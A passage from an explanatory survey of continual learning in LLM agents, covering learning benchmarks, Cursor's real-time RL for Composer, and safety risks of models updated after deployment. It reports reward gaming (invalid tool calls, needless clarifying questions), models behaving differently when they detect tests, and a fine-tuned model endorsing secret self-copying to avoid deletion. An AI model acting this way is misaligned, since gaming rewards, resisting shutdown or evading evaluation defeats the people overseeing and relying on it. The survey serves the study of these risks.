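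Nobody has yet entered a system that changes its weights. In a talk also titled *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa (2026) predicts that such systems will do best in the long run, but expects easy gains from better notes and contexts for another year or two. The newest model on the leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.7, from April. Learning scores on EBR-bench changed completely after that, so current models would probably do better on this benchmark too. Snorkel AI is still preparing a human baseline, so it is unclear how much of the remaining three-quarters of the possible improvement people would achieve.

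#### Typical failures

With everything in its context, Sonnet 4.6 clearly learned in the sales and radio series. It improved very little at poker, fixing the program or estimating patients' survival. The experts thought the survival studies contained a learnable pattern, but no system found it, and spurious correlations seem to have misled the systems.

In some failures, the system ignored evidence it already had. In one run of the sales series, the agent took its first score to mean that its forecast was too high, so it lowered the forecast. It then decided that the new forecast was too low and went back to the first one, whereas a person would have tried something in between. In the survival series, an agent with a notepad dismissed relevant definitions because it wrongly believed they came from "a different study schema".

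More storage wouldn't have fixed either mistake. Asawa guessed that simple context did better than agents that edit their own notes because a model may be more confident in what it has written down and slower to change it. The contradictions that Generality Labs found in the EBR-bench notes fit this explanation, though they could also come from carelessness.

Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain between the first task after a change such as the migration, when only older lessons can help, and later tasks, when the system has had feedback about the new conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained the most on the first task but adapted less well afterwards. Plain context and Claude Code adapted fast, but GPT-5.4 with plain context gained almost nothing immediately after a change. Notes may therefore help a system carry over what still applies, though they may also make it adapt more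 slowly later. The first measure is close to a check on old tasks, but it tests whether old lessons help under new conditions rather than whether the system can still do the old job.

### Using new facts together with old ones

A system can remember a fact and still fail to use it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, which divides the use of new information into six abilities. The table illustrates them with the importing firm.

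| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Acquiring a fact | Halvorsen's ledger code is K7 |
| Updating it | The code changes to K9, and the agent stops using K7 |
| Resolving an indirect reference | The accountant asks for the code of "the carrier we hired in May" |
| Combining it with older knowledge | The agent works out what the freight rule implies for marine insurance |
| Using it when it is only indirectly relevant | The agent estimates March's profit and includes freight that was unloaded in March but not yet invoiced |
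| Recognising a gap | The agent admits that it has never seen another carrier's code |

The real questions concern news events, changes to open-source software and users' changing preferences. Software generates them and can keep producing new ones, which should make it less likely that later models have seen the answers in training. The researchers found common, systematic failures in both methods that retrieve text and methods that train the weights.

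Retrieval can be expected to fail when a note is only indirectly relevant, because a model won't search for a note without some sign that it's needed. Training should avoid that problem, so its failure is more surprising, but it fits the experiments on the reversal curse, since a model can have a fact in its weights without connecting it to anything else.

ImprintBench is the only one of these tests that directly measures whether a system connects new information to old knowledge. But most of that old knowledge comes from the model's original training, so a system could do well by linking each new fact to accounting principles it learned then, without ever building one new lesson on another.

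### Eight methods on the same tasks

Neither EBR-bench nor Continual Learning Bench includes a system that trains on its experience. A comparison from July 2026 does. Its researchers turned widely used benchmarks into sequences in three ways: new subjects arrived one after another, facts changed after the model's training had ended, or an agent built up experience from one episode to the next. They ran eight methods through the same procedure:

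- GEPA, which rewrites the prompt after studying the model's attempts, and ACE, the playbook system
- ordinary supervised fine-tuning and SDFT, the self-distillation method
- two forms of reinforcement learning, GRPO and SDPO
- cartridges, the small trained caches, and In-place TTT, which changes some of the model's weights as it reads

No method did best at everything. Rewriting the prompt helped the agent adapt quickly to each new stage, but performance on later tasks got worse. Similarly, ACE gained almost nothing on Continual Learning Bench immediately after conditions changed. Instructions tuned to one kind of work can interfere with the next, as a prompt full of freight exceptions might when the agent switches to payroll.

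Distillation was the steadiest way to accumulate knowledge, but it had trouble replacing outdated facts. SDFT keeps the model close to its current behaviour, which may explain both results, since this protects outdated facts along with everything else the model knows. If Halvorsen's code changed from K7 to K9, the agent might keep answering K7 for some time.

Online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps learning from its own attempts, adapted best to changed facts but was sensitive to errors in the reward. Many real changes have just a few plausible outcomes, which helps explain this surprising success, since reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model sometimes gives. A model asked to name an organisation's new head may already give the right person a small probability, and a reward can raise it. The firm would have to be careful with the rewards, though, because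 an accountant who wrongly approved ten postings would train the agent to repeat those errors.

Cartridges and In-place TTT made the model more efficient but barely improved its ability to learn new tasks. This is reasonable, since both methods are mainly meant to store long texts efficiently.

The comparison suggests that whether weights or notes work better depends on how the world changes. For the importing firm, this means training the agent on skills it will need for years, such as reading scanned bills, and keeping codes and policies where the accountant can change them. The finding about changed facts doesn't contradict this, since the accountant can replace a line in a file at once, whereas reinforcement learning needs repeated attempts and reliable rewards.

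### Which of these tests could an agent pass with notes alone?

On EBR-bench, an agent has only its summaries, which are a form of notes. The November results show that a frozen model can use them to get substantially better at a long and unfamiliar game. This is the best evidence so far that useful learning can outlast the context that produced it without any change to the weights.

Good notes should also be enough for most of Continual Learning Bench. In the radio series, the system only has to discover the positions and widths of 13 channels, or 26 numbers. The database's quirks would fit on a page, and so might the weaknesses of a poker opponent who never changes strategy. The systems therefore scored low because the models of early 2026 were bad at finding the patterns, or at trusting and revising what they had found, not because the lessons were too complex to write down. The survival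 studies may be an exception, since nobody yet knows what a successful set of notes for them would look like.

ImprintBench is harder to pass this way because it includes facts that are only indirectly relevant. A firm with 50 rules could put all of them in every context, but with many thousands of facts it would have to rely on retrieval, which ImprintBench's results suggest is still unreliable.

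In the July comparison, the methods that rewrite the prompt are the most similar to using notes alone. They learned quickly but then did worse on later tasks. The harness could prevent some of this by loading different notes for different kinds of work, as Claude Code can do with its rules.

None of the four tests clearly measures whether a system can build a new concept on earlier ones that it also learned after release. EBR-bench comes closest, because a player who controls fatigue gets more rounds, which puts distant objectives within reach and can change which deck is best. But its score counts only objectives, so it doesn't distinguish a player who understood all this from one who found a strong card and wrote down its name.

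Errors compound when lessons depend on one another. An agent that retains each lesson nine times out of ten would average 90% on ten unrelated lessons. But if the tenth lesson required all the others, the agent could use it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A system could therefore score well on a test of separate facts and still soon get stuck in a new science.

Researchers could test whether a model can build on concepts it has only in notes by inventing a subject and teaching it over ten sessions, with each session's concept defined in terms of the one before. They would clear the context after each session, then set problems that require the tenth concept. One copy of the model would keep its own notes, another would train on its experience overnight, and a third would get an expert's notes on the first nine sessions. If the copy with expert notes succeeded and the one with its own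 notes failed, the problem would be what models write down. If both failed but the trained copy succeeded, that would be good evidence that some concepts have to be in the weights before a model can build on them.

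## What happens when a deployed model keeps changing?

An agent that trained on its experience every night would be a slightly different model each morning. Most AI companies avoid this, but Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has tried even faster updates with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trained its own programming model, Composer, on users' reactions to the model's work and could release a new version as often as every five hours.

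### From use to update in five hours

Companies usually train programming models in simulated environments. But it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it, so Cursor used real sessions as well. Each cycle had four steps:

1. Software collected billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turned users' reactions into rewards.
2. Reinforcement learning adjusted Composer's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely.
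3. Cursor tested the new version, partly on its own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. If the tests showed no significant decline, the new version went into service and the next cycle began.

Because the cycle was so short, Composer learned almost entirely from its own latest behaviour. Training on an older version's sessions would have been harder and more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helped. In a trial with Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are small, but they can add up when a company can repeat the process several times a day.

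Cursor had already used the method on Tab, its tool for suggesting a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has plenty of data on which suggestions people accept.

It is unclear whether Composer still changes this fast. Daily Dose of Data Science dates Cursor's description of the method to March 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 in July. Cursor still offered a Composer model in August, and the whole product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

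Other companies' models learn from use more slowly. Grok 4.5, which Cursor and SpaceXAI released in July, was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how developers worked with agents, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in January 2026, explained that OpenAI and Anthropic can likewise use feedback from users in a later version but not in the one in service. This still seems to be true in December, since both companies release their leading models as numbered versions.

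All these updates go to every user, so they don't suit lessons that hold at only one firm. Suppose 70% of firms date freight bills by the invoice and 30% by unloading, and nothing in the context shows which kind of firm the agent is working for. An agent that always uses the invoice date is right 70% of the time. One that uses the invoice date 70% of the time and the unloading date 30% of the time is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so reinforcement learning pushes the shared model towards the majority's rule. Even if the importing firm corrected the agent every day, the model could still learn the majority's rule. Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but for now most firms have to put their own rules in notes.

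### Which experiences are worth learning from?

A user's reaction is an unreliable sign of quality. Someone who keeps an edit may have missed a bug in it, and someone who replies angrily may have given unclear instructions. Jackson and colleagues therefore needed large batches of sessions to make progress.

Detecting a small improvement takes a large sample. If users keep 80% of a model's edits and an update would raise this to 81%, the difference would be twice its standard error only after about 12,600 edits from each version. A tool with Cursor's traffic could collect these quickly, but a firm that posts 30 freight bills a day would need more than two years to compare two versions this way. It could save time by testing both on old bills with known answers.

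The delay before feedback also matters. Users usually reacted to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Agents that work alone for longer will get feedback less often, but it should be clearer because the user will be judging a finished result. If nobody notices a bookkeeping agent's mistake until the audit, the agent will already have trained on hundreds of its own unchecked entries.

Models can also exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded any session in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, such as a file reader. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded sessions didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid commands as failures.

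A later problem was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it began asking clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits. For example, if a good edit scores 1 point, a bad one loses 1, and a question scores 0, then attempting a task with a 40% chance of success scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average. Asking a question therefore scores better, even when the instructions are clear. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits over time and changed the reward.

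Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users who want to get something done will notice. This is convincing for broken commands, but less so for behaviour that users like and shouldn't get. If a model correctly refuses to help someone attack a computer system, that person will probably reply with dissatisfaction, and training that reduced such replies could also reduce refusals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how this could happen without an attacker. Many users who argue with a refusal have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction could gradually learn to give in to everyone who argues. Jackson and colleagues report no such effect in Composer.

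### Private data and bad lessons

Training on real sessions can also put private information into shared weights. If the importing firm's agent were trained this way on Halvorsen's ledger code, K7, the code might turn up in another firm's books.

One safeguard is to leave some users' data out of training. With Cursor's Privacy Mode on, neither Cursor nor any model provider trains on a user's data, according to *Privacy and Term of Use of Grok Bot with Cursor account*, a thread on the company's forum. More than 50% of users have the setting on, according to Cursor's security page as quoted in another thread, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. The model therefore learns only from the remaining users. Firms with sensitive work are probably the most likely to opt out, so the model would learn least about the kind of work they do.

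Mistakes in handling data are also harder to undo after training. In July, users found that Grok Build, then a separate coding tool from xAI, was uploading their private files. Willison (2026) quotes one user who saw it take login keys, a password database, documents and photos. Elon Musk promised to delete everything uploaded until then, and xAI disabled the feature. But if a company has already trained a model on a file, deleting the file doesn't change the model's weights.

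The same is true of a wrong lesson. The accountant can delete the line "Ignore the dates on invoices" from a notes file, but nobody can find its equivalent in a trillion weights. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with people who worked on Composer 2, describes a full model of about a terabyte. One step of training changed it so little that the compressed difference might be 20 times smaller, which is still about 50 gigabytes.

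A company can restore a saved copy of the model from before the bad update. But if the model updates every five hours and the company discovers the problem a week later, restoring that copy also discards about 33 later updates. To recover what the model learned from them without the bad update, the company would have to repeat the later training. That requires keeping all the sessions used in it, which increases the risk to privacy.

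### Tests of a model that has since changed

Before releasing a model, a company or a government institute may spend weeks testing whether it helps with cyberattacks, deceives users or ignores instructions. The results apply to the weights that were tested. If the model were updated every five hours, two weeks of testing would span 67 new versions, and the report would already be out of date when it was published.

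Chan made a similar point in the second half of the talk at ICML 2026, that many methods for evaluating and aligning models, including the usual training from human or AI feedback, assume a single, unchanging base model. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts by Subramani et al. on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, examines what would follow if that assumption failed. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that safety training now has the advantage of coming last. A company chooses the final training data carefully and then stops training. If the model keeps learning after deployment, the last influence on it is whatever its job rewards. The post compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

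Forgetting could also affect safety training, because the weights that make a model refuse a dangerous request aren't separate from those that make it perform its tasks well.

Cursor tests every version before release, which reduces this risk, but comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline. Suppose every update lowers the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests by 0.1 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 such requests, that is one fewer refusal, which nobody would notice. After a month, or 144 updates, the rate would have fallen by 14.4 percentage points. To catch this, the company would also have to compare every version with the original.

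Tests can also miss changes that appear only in real use. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and then behave differently. A model that keeps learning could get better at telling simulations from real use. Constant testing might make this problem worse if the test sessions ended up in the training data.

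### Side effects of a new fact

Even harmless-looking material can change how a model behaves in other contexts. Chan connects this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument that beliefs form a web, so revising one may require changing others. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* describes an experiment that comes close to testing this. A researcher invented the fact that, in 2027, a prestigious scientific consortium concludes that 11 leading AI systems count as moral persons. The researcher then trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents that took this for granted. None of the documents told the model to behave differently.

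The model then answered 50 questions about an imaginary AI that had stolen from its user because it wanted to be paid. It almost never sided with the AI before training, but did so in 38% of its answers afterwards. In longer interviews about the welfare of AI systems, it also called itself a moral person, although that wasn't one of the 11. In one interview, it said yes to secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion.

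In five simulated workplace scenarios, including one in which it was about to be shut down, the model behaved much as it had before. The new belief seemed to matter mainly when something in the conversation cued it. The study tested only one fact on one model, with five runs of each scenario, and the fact was directly about how people should treat AI. It is good evidence that training on a fact can change a model's stated values, but much weaker evidence that it changes how the model acts in workplace scenarios.

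Learning facts unrelated to values can also cause side effects. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* tested 1,320 texts and found that learning a new fact can make a model apply it in unrelated contexts. For example, the importer's agent might start giving the code K7 to other carriers. The researchers could predict the size of the effect from the probability the model assigned to a text's key words before training, so a developer could identify risky texts in advance. Adding intermediate explanations to a text, or leaving out part of the weight update, reduced the effect by 50% to 95%.

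Dang et al. (2026) found that training models on unfamiliar knowledge made them pay less attention to the important names in a question. As a result, the models invented answers, including on tasks other than the one they were trained on. Adding a little familiar material near the end of training greatly reduced the problem. Training on false material may do broader damage. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training made true and false statements harder to tell apart in the model's internal representations, which is a reason to check users' corrections before training on them.

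### Slower updates and removable ones

The simplest answer is to update less often. Subramani et al. expect companies to keep their fastest-changing agents mostly in-house and to release tested snapshots as often as they can evaluate them. Each snapshot would be a fixed model that outsiders could also test. But if snapshots came out monthly, users might wait weeks for new lessons and for corrections to dangerous habits. Fast updates have a safety benefit because a developer who sees an agent misbehave in a new situation can quickly retrain it.

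The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests retesting a model only when it has moved more than a set distance from the version that passed its tests. This would avoid many tests, but someone has to decide how to measure that distance. One candidate is the KL divergence that predicted forgetting in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. But an average over ordinary requests could stay small even if the model's answers to a few dangerous ones changed completely.

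It also suggests looking inside the model. If researchers knew which internal features, say 50 of them, produced refusals, they could check those after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. They don't yet have mature tools for tracking such features as the weights change.

Adapters are easier to undo. Once the firm removed a bad one, the original model's test results would apply again, but those results don't cover the model with an adapter loaded. If 10,000 customers each trained an adapter overnight, their provider would have 10,000 models to test every morning and would probably have to settle for a short automatic test of each.

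Companies could also make a model's basic character harder to change. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* recommends research on training that would preserve that character even when later training pushes against it. Companies could repeat some of this training before each update, though this would take more computation and might slow learning. The post also recommends making text-based memory more competitive, so that companies have less reason to change the weights.

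### Notes can change an agent too

Readable notes avoid many of these problems, but an agent's behavior can still change while its weights stay fixed. In the experiment on moral personhood, the model sided with the AI far more often when its prompt included a summary of the invented fact than when it had been trained on the fact. The researcher suspects that the trained model needed a cue, such as the year 2027, to recall the fact, whereas the prompt kept it in context.

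Notes can also make a passing thought permanent. An agent might decide whether helpfulness or honesty comes first when the two conflict. If it writes that decision down, the note could affect its later sessions and any other agents that share the file. Saved tools carry similar risks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that agents that develop through their own experience still exploited rewards and reused unsafe tools at non-negligible rates, and that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. In the same paper, agents that interacted in an online environment called Moltbook didn't seem to become less safe.

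Pre-release tests have a similar weakness for agents that keep notes, because they usually examine an agent with an empty memory. After six months at the importing firm, the same weights work with hundreds of notes, many of which depend on earlier ones. Testers could invent a memory of that length, but Subramani et al. doubt that it would contain the same chains of cause and effect as a real one. They also point out that files are easy to copy. An agent whose lessons are all in text could reproduce itself elsewhere without anyone having to steal the model's weights.

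If a note makes the agent go wrong, the firm can at least search for the cause. With 400 notes, it could load half of them, see whether the mistake recurs, and keep halving whichever half causes it. If a single note is to blame, this takes at most nine tests. If two notes cause the mistake only in combination, the search could fail, and the accountant would have to read the file.
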